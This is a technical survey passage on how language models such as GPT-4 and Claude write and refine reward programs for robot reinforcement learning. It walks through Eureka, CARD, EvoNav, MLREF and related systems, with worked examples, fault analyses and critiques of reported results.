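Free-form code can express stages, such as rewarding the lift only after the robot has gripped the object. Xie and colleagues tested whether stages matter by removing all the if-statements from expert-written rewards, which turned them into plain sums. On three easier tasks, the sums did about as well as rewards the model wrote without an example, but agents trained with the sums failed on three harder tasks. The test used reinforcement learning, so it does not show that sums are inadequate for the planner Yu and colleagues used.

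### A reward program line by line

The following program rewards a robot arm for lifting a cube by 0.2 metres. GPT-4 wrote the original in Text2Reward from a prompt that included an example. This version is shorter and has simpler names.

```python
1  def reward(robot, cube, goal):
2      height = cube.z - cube.half_size
3      still = max(abs(robot.joint_speeds)) <= 0.2
4      if height >= goal and still:
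5          return 5
6      r = 1 - tanh(5 * distance(robot.hand, cube))
7      if robot.grasps(cube):
8          r += 1
9          r += 1 - tanh(5 * abs(goal - height))
10     return r
```

Line 1 names the inputs to the function, which the simulator calls at every step. The simulator stores the position of the cube's centre, so line 2 calculates how far the bottom of the cube is above the table. Line 3 checks that none of the robot's joints is moving faster than 0.2 radians per second. If the cube is high enough and the joints are moving slowly enough, lines 4 and 5 return 5 points and skip the rest of the function.

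Line 6 rewards the robot for moving its hand towards the cube. Because tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the distance grows, the term falls from 1 at zero distance to 0.54 at 10 centimetres and 0.10 at 30 centimetres. Line 7 starts the second stage, which applies only while the robot holds the cube. Line 8 adds 1 for the grip. Line 9 adds 0.24 while the cube is on the table and 1 when it reaches the target height. Line 10 returns the sum, which cannot exceed 3 before the robot succeeds.

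Whether this reward is safe depends on whether the episode ends on success, which is set outside the reward program. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that holds the cube just below the target forever collects a discounted total of almost 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60. If the episode continues after success, holding the cube at the target yields 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100, so the agent should finish the lift. If the episode ends on success, finishing yields a single reward of 5, so the agent does better by keeping the cube just below the target.

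Without an example, GPT-4 wrote a reward for the same task that was a plain sum of terms, with no stages. Gripping the cube was worth 0.2 per step, while raising it from the table to the target improved the reward by only about 0.07 per step. A comment in the code describes one term as keeping the cube at the goal height, but the term grows as the cube rises further above that height. This does no harm, because another term penalises the same error four times as heavily. Xie and colleagues attribute the weaker results of such programs to their lack of stages.

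The example probably supplied the weights as well as the stages. The model's reward for lifting gives 5 points for success and 1 for the grip, as does the expert's reward for a related task, moving a cube to a given position. Conversely, the model's reward for moving the cube gives 2.25 points for success and 0.25 for the grip, as does the expert's reward for lifting. Xie and colleagues instead credit the model with tuning these weights, since its reward for moving the cube beat the expert's.

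### Checks before full training

A training run can take hours, so most systems first look for programs that cannot work. Xie and colleagues read 200 generated programs by hand. Of the 100 written without an example in the prompt, 13 had errors. Six used a variable that belonged to a different class, three used a variable that did not exist, three had faulty syntax or mismatched array sizes, and one called the wrong package. A syntax check alone would have missed most of these. Text2Reward therefore runs each program and returns any error message to the model for correction, which reduced the error rate from about 10% to nearly zero.

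Eureka relies partly on generating many programs to get one that runs. It requests 16 per round, and in every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one from the first round ran. If each program independently had a 50% chance of failing, all 16 would fail about once in 65,000 rounds. At a 90% chance of failing, they would all fail in 19% of rounds.

Wang and colleagues run generated code in a sandbox that allows only basic operations, such as absolute values and minima. The sandbox calls the function with dummy inputs and allows up to three retries after an error. In one set of experiments, it rejected 29 attempts by DeepSeek V4 Pro and none by two Claude models. In 14 of the 29 rejected attempts, the sandbox could not find the function in the reply, and in 11 the code tried to import a forbidden package.

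These checks show that a program runs, but not that it rewards the right thing. One of the Text2Reward programs, written for opening a cabinet door, gives the robot 1 point for every step on which the door handle is at rest, even if the door is closed and untouched. The robot can still gain in the long run by opening the door and leaving it open, but it loses that point on every step while the door is moving.

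CARD, a reward-writing system that Sun, Liu and colleagues published in 2025, tests a reward program before training with it. It applies the new reward to stored episodes and checks that successful ones receive a higher total than failed ones. If they do not, the language model revises the program without a training run. The test takes little compute because the episodes already exist.

This check can only compare behaviour already in the store. In the five-cell corridor with a bonus of 0.2 for entering B, walking straight to the goal has a return of 1.06 and standing still has a return of 0. If the store contains only these two episodes, the faulty reward passes. It fails if the store also contains an episode in which an agent went in and out of B for 20 moves, since that episode has a return of 1.32. But agents are unlikely to produce such an episode before training with the faulty reward.

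### Faults in programs that run

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examines the faults that remain after such checks. Wang and colleagues mostly used MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds in which an agent sees a seven-by-seven patch of cells and has to find keys, open doors or avoid lava. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, wrote the reward functions. These could read facts such as what the agent was carrying and could store notes during an episode, which let them avoid giving the same bonus twice. The agents trained for 3,000 episodes with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the researchers measured success over the last 100. They repeated most experiments with ten random seeds, using a new reward program for each seed.

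One of the most damaging faults was a per-step reward that outweighed the reward for reaching the goal. In DoorKey-8×8, a grid world with a key and a locked door, one program gave the agent 0.02 for each step forward. The agent walked in circles, collected a high total and reached the goal in about 5% of episodes. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, an agent that always moved forward would collect 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2 from this term, while the environment's own reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. An agent that spent a third of its steps turning would still collect about 1.3.

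CARD's ranking test could probably catch this fault. A failed episode with 150 forward steps would earn 3 points from the bonus, while a quick success with 15 forward steps would earn at most 1.3 points, with 0.3 from the bonus and up to 1 for the goal.

Some programs also used the interface incorrectly. In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent left and action 2 moves it forward, but some programs treated the action numbers as directions. Others read fields the prompt had not listed. A subtler mistake of this type appears in the sample program in *Eureka* for turning an object, which measures the mismatch between the current rotation q and the target rotation g as |q·g − 1|/2. Simulators usually store rotations as quaternions, sets of four numbers in which q and −q describe the same orientation. If the object is perfectly aligned but its quaternion has the opposite sign, the mismatch is 1, the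 largest possible value, and the rotation reward is practically zero. The program still runs normally, and the fault affects training only if the simulator produces such sign changes.

Shaping rewards too weak to affect learning were less common. Wang and colleagues found them hard to distinguish from a failure of the training algorithm, because in both cases the agent earns little reward and rarely succeeds.

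### Diagnosing faults from a short training run

To detect these faults automatically, the researchers trained an agent for 500 episodes under each new reward and applied fixed rules to the result.

| Warning | Condition |
|---|---|
| Possible reward hacking | Mean reward above 0.5 and success rate below 20% |
| Shaping too weak | Mean reward below 0.1 and success rate below 10% |
| Learning has stalled | Success rate between 10% and 70%, improvement below 5 points, more than 1,000 episodes |

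The model then received its old code, the success rate, the mean reward and any warnings, and wrote a new version. This repeated for up to three rounds, stopping early if the success rate reached 95%. An agent then trained from scratch under the final reward. The rule for stalled learning could not apply to the standard grid-world runs, because they ended after 500 episodes.

In one DoorKey-8×8 run, the first reward program gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. The agent succeeded in 29% of episodes. Its success rate rose to 67% and then 78% in the next two short runs, and reached 99% in full training. The final program had no bonus for holding the key, gave slightly more for opening the door and penalised the agent for standing still too long.

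At these success rates, none of the three warnings could have appeared. The model still had help from a fixed list of common faults, which was included in every revision prompt. The first item was an instruction not to add per-step bonuses.

The average results across ten seeds show large gains on some tasks. "One-shot" means a single program without revision.

| Success rate | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Hand-written |
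|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Refinement adds at most 1,500 training episodes, but extra training does not explain the gains. Agents trained for 4,500 episodes with the one-shot rewards reached 57.9% on DoorKey-8×8 and 54.8% on KeyCorridor. On LavaGap and FourRooms, the refined programs were better than the one-shot programs, but agents did best without any added reward.

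### How much the diagnosis contributes

The refined condition differed from the one-shot condition in two ways, because the model received both training results and the fixed list of faults. Wang and colleagues used two controls to separate the effects of these changes.

| Information for each revision, besides the old code | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and mean reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
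| The same, plus the fixed list of faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus the list and the warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The fixed list accounts for 19 of the 29 points between the first and last rows on DoorKey-8×8, and for 59 of the 75 points on KeyCorridor. The remaining 10 and 16 points, which came with the warnings, could be due to chance. On DoorKey-8×8, one seed reached 1% with the fixed list and 100% with the warnings added, which accounts for 9.9 of the 10 points when averaged over ten seeds. The warnings may have caused that improvement, but one run isn't enough to show that they generally help.

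In a stricter experiment, the one-shot condition included the fixed guidance and a complete description of the interface. For each of ten seeds, both conditions started from the same reward program, so they differed only in whether the model could revise that program after seeing the results. The experiment covered three language models and two tasks.

| Model | Task | One-shot | Refined | Difference in points | Corrected p-value |
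|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 | 1.00 |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 | 1.00 |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 | 1.00 |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 | 1.00 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if refinement had no effect. The correction raises the p-values because a chance difference is more likely to appear among six comparisons than in one. None of the six p-values is close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

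This does not show that refinement is useless. Opus 5 improved on KeyCorridor in four of the ten pairs and tied in the other six. The test considers every combination of signs for the nonzero differences, and four differences allow only 16 combinations. Even with all four being improvements, the p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, and multiplying by six gives 0.75. To get below 0.05, at least eight of the ten pairs would have had to differ, all in the same direction. That was unlikely because Opus 5 started at 84%, so many of its first programs were already good and had little room for improvement.

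The better prompt itself seems to have helped. Haiku's one-shot programs reached 79.2% and 52.1% here, compared with 58.3% and 31.2% under the basic prompt, though these were separate experiments with large differences between seeds. The interface errors also disappeared, as none of the initial or final programs used an undocumented field or an invalid action number. The basic prompt may therefore have caused many of the earlier interface errors. A designer can prevent such errors by describing every variable, which takes less work than diagnosing a failed run.

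KeyCorridor also gave unstable results. The same refinement procedure reached 86.7% with ten seeds but only 55.2% in a rerun with five. In another test, with three seeds per condition, removing the reward-hacking rule raised success from 71% to 100%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the rule raised false alarms and caused the model to rewrite working programs.

### False alarms in locomotion

The reward-hacking rule failed more clearly on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, which have to run or hop forwards. These tasks have no yes-or-no criterion for success, so the software always recorded a success rate of zero. The mean reward was around 2,000, far above the threshold of 0.5. The rule therefore reported reward hacking in every round, and the model responded by removing useful terms from its reward.

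The evidence that refinement did harm comes mainly from what the model deleted, and the final scores show less damage. On HalfCheetah, the refined rewards led to a mean return of 2,040, compared with 2,190 for one-shot rewards, but returns varied by several hundred points between seeds. On Hopper, the refined rewards did slightly better, at 525 compared with 485.

The researchers then replaced the rule for these tasks with one that compares the two halves of the short training run and triggers a warning to the model if the return falls by more than 10% or changes by less than 5%. This removed the false alarms, but the returns were not clearly better than those from one-shot rewards, at 2,215 on HalfCheetah and 472 on Hopper. Hopper agents reached 882 when they trained on the environment's default reward for 1,600 episodes, the total budget of the original refinement procedure. Hopper therefore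 needed more training rather than a different reward, and none of the rules tests for that.

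## Training, scoring and revising: the search loop

Fixed rules for spotting bad rewards can also flag good ones, as the false alarms on HalfCheetah and Hopper showed. Eureka has no such rules and uses only the task score to choose which candidate the language model revises.

### Eureka step by step

A run of Eureka has five rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The language model, GPT-4 in the original experiments, writes 16 reward programs in response to the same prompt.
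2. PPO trains one policy under each program that runs.
3. The system measures the task score F of each policy and picks the round's winner.
4. If the winner beats every reward from earlier rounds, it becomes the stored result.
5. The system summarises how the winner's training went and puts this summary, the reward reflection, into the next prompt together with the winner's code.

After the fifth round, the system returns the stored result. Such a search can get stuck on a mediocre reward, so Ma and colleagues ran it five times for each environment, with new first drafts each time, and used the best result.

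The system stores the best reward found so far, but the model revises the winner of the latest round, which may score lower. If the winners of the first three rounds score 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, the system stores the 0.8 reward but prompts the model to revise the 0.5 one. The 0.8 reward is no longer in the prompt because Ma and colleagues kept only the latest winner and its reflection there to save space.

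Each run produced 16 candidates in each of five rounds, or 80 in total. Five runs per environment made 400 candidates, or 11,600 across the study's 29 environments. A run took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, so each environment took up to 40 processor-days. This was practical because the simulator, Isaac Gym, runs on graphics processors and can make policy learning up to a thousand times faster. If each policy took ten hours to train in a slower simulator, a laboratory training 16 at once would need 250 hours for the same 400 candidates.

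### Reward reflection

The model can infer from a low task score that a reward is poor, but not which term is at fault. The reward reflection therefore lists the value of every reward component and the task score at regular points during training, along with the maximum, mean and minimum of each. It also shows how well the chosen learning algorithm optimized each term, which no one can tell from the code.

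The prompt includes instructions for interpreting the numbers. If success stays near zero, the model must rewrite the whole reward. If a component hardly changes, the model should treat this as a failure of learning and consider rescaling, rewriting or discarding the component. If one component is much larger than the others, the model must scale it down.

The following invented reflection is for a robot arm that has to press a button:

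| | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Press | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Success rate | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Suppose the arm has learned to reach the button but rarely presses it, and the reward's press term is e^(−50d), where d is the distance in metres that the button still has to travel. With 8 centimetres to go, the term is 0.018, and pressing the button by the first centimetre raises it by only 0.012. If the language model changes the 50 to 10, the same centimetre adds 0.047, about four times as much. But the arm now also receives 0.45 per step without pressing the button at all, which makes a different fault more likely.

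Ma and colleagues tested the value of reflection by giving the model only the task scores. The average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, and it fell most on tasks with many joints and sensors.

The advice about flat components is risky when F is incomplete. For example, a penalty for pressing too hard stays at zero if the arm presses gently, so the model may follow the prompt and discard the penalty as useless. If a later policy succeeds more often by pressing harder, and F does not measure force, neither the scores nor the remaining components will show that the penalty is missing.

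The sample program for turning an object shows how revisions can fix one fault and add another. An early version added the distance between fingertip and object to the reward, so the hand earned more reward by staying away. A later version replaced this with a term that grows as the fingertip approaches. The model also sharpened the rotation term by raising its coefficient from 20 to 30, and added the faulty penalty for fast spinning.

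### One round on a button-press task

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* follows one round of a real Eureka search on Meta-World's button-press task. The language model wrote eight rewards, labelled A to H, and all passed the check for errors. PPO then trained a policy on each reward for a million simulation steps. The policy trained with A pressed the button in 89% of test episodes, while the one trained with H never did. Eureka kept A and reported to the model how A's components, which included terms for reaching, pressing and centring, had changed during training. The model then revised A to produce A′.

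The researchers give this revision as an example of a wider pattern, in which later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients in the weighted sum without changing its structure much. In those rounds, the language model does roughly what the optimiser in AutoRL did, except that the language model wrote the template itself. If the first eight programs all lack a term that the task needs, adjusting coefficients will not add it.

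Eureka did not use all the information from the round. Averages over training do not show why the best policy failed 11% of episodes. Eureka also discarded the other seven rewards, including any good terms in them, although each took as much training as A.

### Keeping more than one candidate

Several systems keep lower-scoring candidates as well as the best one. REvolve divides its candidates into groups, called islands, which evolve in parallel. The language model changes one reward function or combines two from the same island, and the result joins the island only if its score is at least the island's average. A reward function that scores below the overall best can therefore survive and contribute a useful term later.

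*RF-Agent* (2026) arranges the rewards in a tree, with each revision as a branch of the reward it came from. The system uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, to decide which branch to extend. In its standard form, the method picks the branch with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n)

where Q is the branch's score so far, n the number of visits to it, N the number of visits to its parent, and c a constant that sets how much to explore. Suppose one branch has a score of 0.89 after 15 visits and another has 0.70 after 3. With c = 0.5, they get 1.11 and 1.19, so the search returns to the weaker branch. Eureka would have dropped it.

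RF-Agent also counters the tendency to adjust only coefficients. It has separate instructions for changing a reward's structure, changing its weights and combining it with one of the best rewards so far. A language model rates each design, and the search uses the rating to guide exploration. The rating requires no policy training, but it can only catch faults that are recognisable in the code. Every reward in the tree still needs its own trained policy, which *RF-Agent* lists as a limitation.

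R\*, which Li, Hao and colleagues published in 2025, handles a reward's structure and its numerical parameters separately. A quarter of each batch of rewards comes from crossover, in which a program copies a component from one stored reward into another without calling the language model. A good component can therefore stay in use after the reward it came from is dropped. To set the parameters, the language model writes small programs, called critics, that compare short pieces of recorded behaviour. R\* then uses the Bradley–Terry model to adjust the parameters until the reward ranks the pieces as the critics do.

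For example, suppose a reward for opening a drawer adds a term for having the hand near the handle, with weight 1, and a term for how far the drawer is open, with weight 0.5. In one behaviour, the hand is at the handle of a closed drawer and the terms are 0.9 and 0, so the reward is 0.9. In another, the drawer is half open and the terms are 0.3 and 0.5, so the reward is only 0.55. If the critics rank the second behaviour higher, the weight on opening must rise above 1.2 to match their ranking, which can be calculated without training a policy.

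Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024), in *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, had earlier applied a similar method to a single reward. They reasoned that language models are poor at choosing exact numbers but better at ranking outcomes. They cite a model that set a robot's torso height to 0.3 metres for a moonwalk and, when asked why, called the value arbitrary. In their system, the language model ranks runs from text descriptions, and the system updates the reward's parameters only if the update reduces the disagreement between the model's ranking and the reward's.

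This fitting can't correct for something that both the reward and the critics leave out, such as contact force. Zeng and colleagues define the problem so that the ranking depends on the last state of each run, which means it cannot penalise an arm that hit something on the way to a good final position.

The newest of these methods, *R²E* (October 2026), gives the language model three roles, Explorer, Guardian and Evolver, to balance trying new designs against cautious refinement. It keeps the best reward functions from the whole search as permanent references, which avoids revising a winner that is worse than its predecessor. The paper leaves open how to learn from failed rewards and how to decide when to stop searching.

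### Carrying over policies and experience

Eureka throws away the policies as well as the losing rewards. Every candidate in every round starts with an untrained network, which has to learn again how to move the robot at all. ROSKA, the system introduced in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (2024), passes this skill on. In the first round, GPT-4o writes six rewards, and the policy that does best trains for a further 2,500 epochs. In later rounds, each new candidate starts from a blend of the best policy so far and a random network:

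θ = αθ_best + (1 − α)θ_random

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. With α = 1, the new policy inherits everything, including behavior that the new reward should correct. With α = 0, it starts from scratch, as in Eureka. ROSKA runs short training trials to choose α. It also keeps requesting new rewards until one beats the current best.

This changes what the task score measures. Suppose an inherited policy already presses the button 80% of the time, and training with a new reward only makes it press more firmly, raising success to 90%. The search selects the new reward, but an untrained agent might never learn to find the button with it. ROSKA returns the final policy, so this does no harm if the designer only needs the policy. It matters if someone later uses the selected reward to train a new policy from scratch, for instance after changing the robot.

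LaRes, a 2025 system by Li, Tang and colleagues, trains several agents at once, each with its own model-written reward, and lets them share recorded experience. The agents use algorithms that can learn from actions another agent took. The simulator's response to an action does not depend on the reward, so LaRes stores every step once and recalculates the reward for each agent. Five agents that each need a million steps could in principle share one million instead of collecting five million.

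The system uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent collects the next data, so it picks each agent about as often as that agent is likely to be the best. At intervals, the language model rewrites the less successful rewards based on the best one, and their agents restart as copies of the best agent. The shared data come mostly from agents that did well early on, so a reward that favours a quite different way of doing the task may look poor because the data contain hardly any examples of it.

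In LIMEN, by Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), each candidate is a program that defines both the reward and what the policy observes. Changing the reward alone is not always enough. For example, a policy cannot learn to grasp a handle if its inputs don't include the handle's position. An archive sorts the candidates by the number of observed quantities and the complexity of the program, and keeps the best one in each category, so a simple program can be kept even if a complicated one performs better.

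An incomplete score can also do more harm in the wider search. If F doesn't account for people near the robot, a program can remove their positions from the policy's inputs without lowering its score, and may even score highest because the policy has less to learn. Replacing the reward and retraining the policy can correct an unsuitable reward, but a policy without these inputs can't learn to keep its distance from people under any reward.

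### Training less in the early stages

Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, reduced the number of full training runs by testing rewards cheaply first. Their simulated robot crosses a square of 12 by 12 metres with up to 20 people walking in it. The search has three stages, each with eight candidates:

| Stage | Rounds | Test of each candidate |
|---|---|---|
| I | 10 | Comparison with stored episodes, no training |
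| II | 16 | Small policy, 8,000 training steps |
| III | 3 | Full policy, 10 million simulation steps |

If all eight candidates go through the last stage, there are 24 full training runs, compared with 80 in a single Eureka run. The 128 runs in Stage II are short.

Stage I uses 100 stored scenarios with ten recorded routes each. Simple rules rank the routes, putting success first, then progress towards the goal, and collisions last. The candidate reward function ranks the same routes by the total reward it would have given each one. The candidate's score is the average rank correlation between the two rankings. This takes minutes on an ordinary processor.

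The correlation penalizes mistakes of the same size equally, wherever they occur in the ranking. With ten routes, a reward that swaps the top two and ranks the rest correctly has a correlation of 1 − 12/990, or 0.988, the same as if it had swapped two adjacent bad routes instead. If the top two are a success and a near miss, the reward scores stopping just short of the goal above reaching it, which is the worst mistake it could make for training. Like CARD's test, the correlation can't detect an exploit that appears in none of the stored routes.

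Stage II can catch some of these faults, but it favours rewards that produce quick progress. A reward that improves performance only after long training will score poorly after 8,000 steps, and an exploit that takes longer to discover will go undetected. The method relies on rewards keeping roughly the same ranking from one stage to the next. In the main text, Zhao and colleagues support this by showing that the scores have similar distributions in all three stages, but the distributions could be identical even if the best reward in one stage were the worst in another.

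The finished rewards did well on the main measures. The results below are from the harder setting, where people could change direction and differed in size and speed. The hand-written reward comes from CrowdNav++, an existing navigation system whose network all four policies used.

| | Hand-written | Eureka | CARD | EvoNav |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 89.35% | 86.71% | 91.35% | 93.22% |
| Collisions | 7.88% | 10.03% | 6.12% | 4.47% |
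| Timeouts | 2.77% | 3.26% | 2.53% | 2.31% |
| Intrusion time ratio | 4.18 | 7.26 | 7.20 | 7.71 |

The last row measures the share of time the robot spent in places where people were about to walk. This share rose under all three model-written rewards and was highest under EvoNav's. In the easier setting it almost tripled, from 3.06 with the hand-written reward to 8.89 with EvoNav's, even though the robot collided less often.

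The design of the search probably explains the increase in intrusion. The rules in Stage I do not mention intrusion, and the starting reward was a simple template with terms such as a bonus for success, a penalty for collisions and the distance to the goal. In the later stages, the language model saw several measures and ranked the candidates itself, but this did not prevent the increase. The extra intrusion had few consequences in the simulation because the people in it avoid each other but don't react to the robot.

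Most of the improvement in success came from the short training runs. Success rose from 90.11% after Stage I to 92.93% after Stage II and 93.22% after Stage III, but the last gain is smaller than the reported margin of about 0.6 points. Stage III reduced collisions from 5.85% to 4.47%, while timeouts rose from 1.35% to 2.31%. Full training therefore mainly replaced some collisions with timeouts, which may well be preferable in a crowd.

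### Reusing parts of rewards

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, kept the cost of each candidate the same and tried to learn more from it. Their system maintains a pool of reward modules, small functions that each cover one aspect of the task. A reward is a weighted sum of up to five of them:

R = Σₖ wₖmₖ

In each of nine rounds, the language model proposes three revised versions of the pool, in which it can add, delete, modify or rewrite modules. The system builds one reward from each version and trains a policy with it. It then discards every version that scores more than a set margin below the best result so far, and merges the modules of the rest. If none is good enough, it returns to the previous pool and tells the model what failed. Three complete searches take 81 training runs, about the same as the 80 in the Eureka search used for comparison.

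Returning to an earlier pool prevents the setbacks that Eureka's rule allows. On a task in which two robot hands throw and catch an object, Eureka's best score per round fell sharply after a strong first round, while MLREF's scores were steadier.

Liu and colleagues tested the final rewards by training new policies for 20,000 epochs, with five random seeds each. On seven tasks that they group as locomotion, MLREF's average normalised score was 3.29, which is 25.2% above RF-Agent, the better of the two other systems. MLREF came first on four of the seven, with its clearest lead on opening a cabinet. On ten tasks for two robot hands, it averaged 0.708 and Eureka 0.664, a lead of 6.6%, but it came first on only two of the ten. Without the pot-lifting task, where MLREF scored 0.930 and Eureka 0.569, the averages would be 0.683 and 0.674. The case for reusing modules is therefore weak for the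 robot hands.

All three systems trained for only 3,000 epochs per candidate during the search, less than a sixth of the final training. As in EvoNav's Stage II, the search can therefore miss candidates that improve slowly at first and faults that appear only later in training.

MLREF bases half of each module's weight on the language model's judgement and half on how closely the module's value rose and fell with the task score during training. The second half needs no extra measurements because the values are already in the training log. But a module's value can rise with the score without having caused the improvement. For example, a term for staying upright will increase as a walking policy gets better for any reason.

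The correlation is most misleading for modules that restrain the robot. Suppose an arm succeeds more often as it learns to push harder. A module that rewards progress might then have a correlation of 0.8 with the score, and one that rewards gentle contact a correlation of −0.5. If the language model gave both the same weight, MLREF's formula would settle at about 0.75 for progress and 0.25 for gentleness. The gentleness module would lose half its weight because force helps the arm succeed, even though the designer most needs the module in that situation.

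The prompt reinforces this tendency. Before the language model designs any modules, the prompt instructs it not to assume that behaviour has to be smooth, stable or human-like, and adds that "success may arise from aggressive, unstable, or surprising interactions". This is sensible advice for raising a benchmark score in a simulator, but a designer would have to remove it for a robot that will work near people.

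## How much the search gains and which design choices matter

A full Eureka search trains 400 policies for one task. That much training is worthwhile only if the resulting reward is clearly better than one that people would have written, or that the language model would have written in a few attempts. Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with human-written rewards in 2023. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six reward searches with each other in 2026.

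### Eureka against human-written rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came with the simulator Isaac Gym, and 20 came from a benchmark for two robot hands. They reported that Eureka's rewards beat the benchmarks' human-written rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The paper's title calls this human-level reward design, and they call the rewards "super human-level" on their project page.

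Eureka's detailed results are slightly weaker than its headline figure of 83%, which appears to count ties as wins. Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the 20 hand tasks, for a total of 24 of 29 (83%).

The 52% comes from a normalised score:

(Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|

Each term is the task score F of policies trained with that reward, and "sparse" means training directly on F. A score of 1 means performance equal to the human reward's. Some scores were extreme, such as 11.98 for one Eureka reward for opening a cabinet, so Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. The 29 limited scores average 1.52, but the average would be about the same if seven or eight tasks scored 3 and the rest scored 1. The 52% is therefore not necessarily the improvement on a typical task.

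### How fair the comparison was

The human rewards came from the researchers who designed the tasks. Ma and colleagues treat these rewards as expert work, but some barely function. When the task was to pour from a kettle into a bucket, the human reward led to success 11% of the time, and one round of revision by Eureka raised this to 91%. An engineer who saw the 11% success rate would presumably have revised the reward too.

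Eureka and the human side also had different amounts of search. Eureka had 400 attempts per task, while the human side had one finished program, and the paper does not report how many versions the program's writers tried. An equal-effort comparison would give an engineer the same simulator and 400 training runs. The comparison with Language to Rewards, the template-based system, was more even because both systems had produced the same number of programs after Eureka's first round, and Eureka was already ahead at that point.

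The human rewards had an advantage because all final policies trained with PPO settings that suited those rewards. Ma and colleagues suspect that this made Eureka's learning curves less smooth. The 2024 study *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* describes how good reward shapes and good training settings depend on each other. However, Eureka's candidates had trained with the same settings during the search, so Eureka selected rewards that worked well with them. This probably reduced its disadvantage.

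Eureka used F to select its rewards, and Ma and colleagues used it again to report the results. They trained five new policies with each final reward, which reduces the influence of a single lucky run, but the comparison doesn't measure qualities that F leaves out. For example, human designers may have given up some speed for a steadier gait, a trade that the people who preferred the slower of two humanoid runners would have wanted.

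Wang and colleagues report more modest results from smaller searches, each of which produced at most four programs. They compared their refined rewards with hand-written ones whose bonuses they had tuned. The refined rewards had the higher average on seven of 13 tasks and the hand-written ones on six. Most differences were small, but on KeyCorridor the refined rewards led by 57 points. They do not claim that model-written rewards are better in general.

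### What Eureka's ablations tested

Ma and colleagues ran an ablation, removing revision to measure its effect. GPT-4 wrote 32 first drafts of the reward function instead of two rounds of 16. On both benchmarks, the best of the 32 scored lower than the best reward after two rounds, and the researchers concluded that revision was indispensable.

The 28.6% drop without reward reflection is an average over the separate searches for each task, whereas the main results use the best of five searches. Keeping only the best search might hide some of the loss, so the main results would not necessarily fall by as much.

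Ma and colleagues also measured how closely Eureka's rewards and the human rewards moved together during training. The correlation was mostly weak, and lower on harder tasks. A few successful rewards had a negative correlation, which Ma and colleagues interpret as the discovery of new design principles. One of these, for turning an object in a robot hand, had a normalised score of 1.45 and a correlation of −0.26.

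The code of that reward looks more like a lucky mistake than a design principle. It calculates q·g from the current rotation q and the target rotation g, takes x as the smaller of q·g and 1 − q·g, and uses e^(−0.5x) as the rotation term. This term is 1 when the object is perfectly aligned with q·g = 1, but it is also 1 when the object is half a turn away (q·g = 0). It reaches its maximum of 1.65 at q·g = −1, where the object is also perfectly aligned because q and −q represent the same rotation. The reward can therefore still lead the hand to the target.

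In the best-known result, Ma and colleagues trained a simulated hand to spin a pen. They first used a Eureka reward to train the hand to turn the pen to random orientations, then continued training the same policy, with the same reward, on a fixed sequence of orientations that make up a spin. This policy completed many spins in a row, while policies trained only on the first stage or only on the spinning sequence completed none. All three policies used the Eureka reward, so the experiment shows that the two-stage curriculum was necessary, but not that a hand-written reward would have failed with the same curriculum.

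### Six methods under the same conditions

Papers on reward search usually differ in their tasks, language models and training budgets, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a shared program in which each method is a list of settings. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, compared six published methods on 21 tasks: ten from Meta-World, five from MuJoCo, four from Assistax and two from HumanoidBench. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward function.

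Five of the methods trained eight candidates in each of five rounds. This was less than most of them had in their original form and more than RDA had.

| Method | Candidates × rounds, as published | In the comparison | Policies trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 16 × 5 | 8 × 5 | 40 |
| R\* | 16 × 5 | 8 × 5 | 40 |
| REvolve | 16 × 7 | 8 × 5 | 40 |
| RF-Agent | 8 × 11 | 8 × 5 | 40 |
| RDA | 4 × 5 | 8 × 5 | 40 |
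| CARD | 1 × 3 | 1 × 5 | 4 |

Within each benchmark, all methods used the same learning algorithm and settings. For Meta-World and MuJoCo, the researchers chose PPO with its default settings because a stronger algorithm solves several Meta-World tasks under almost any reasonable reward. They repeated each search with ten random seeds on these two benchmarks and five on the others.

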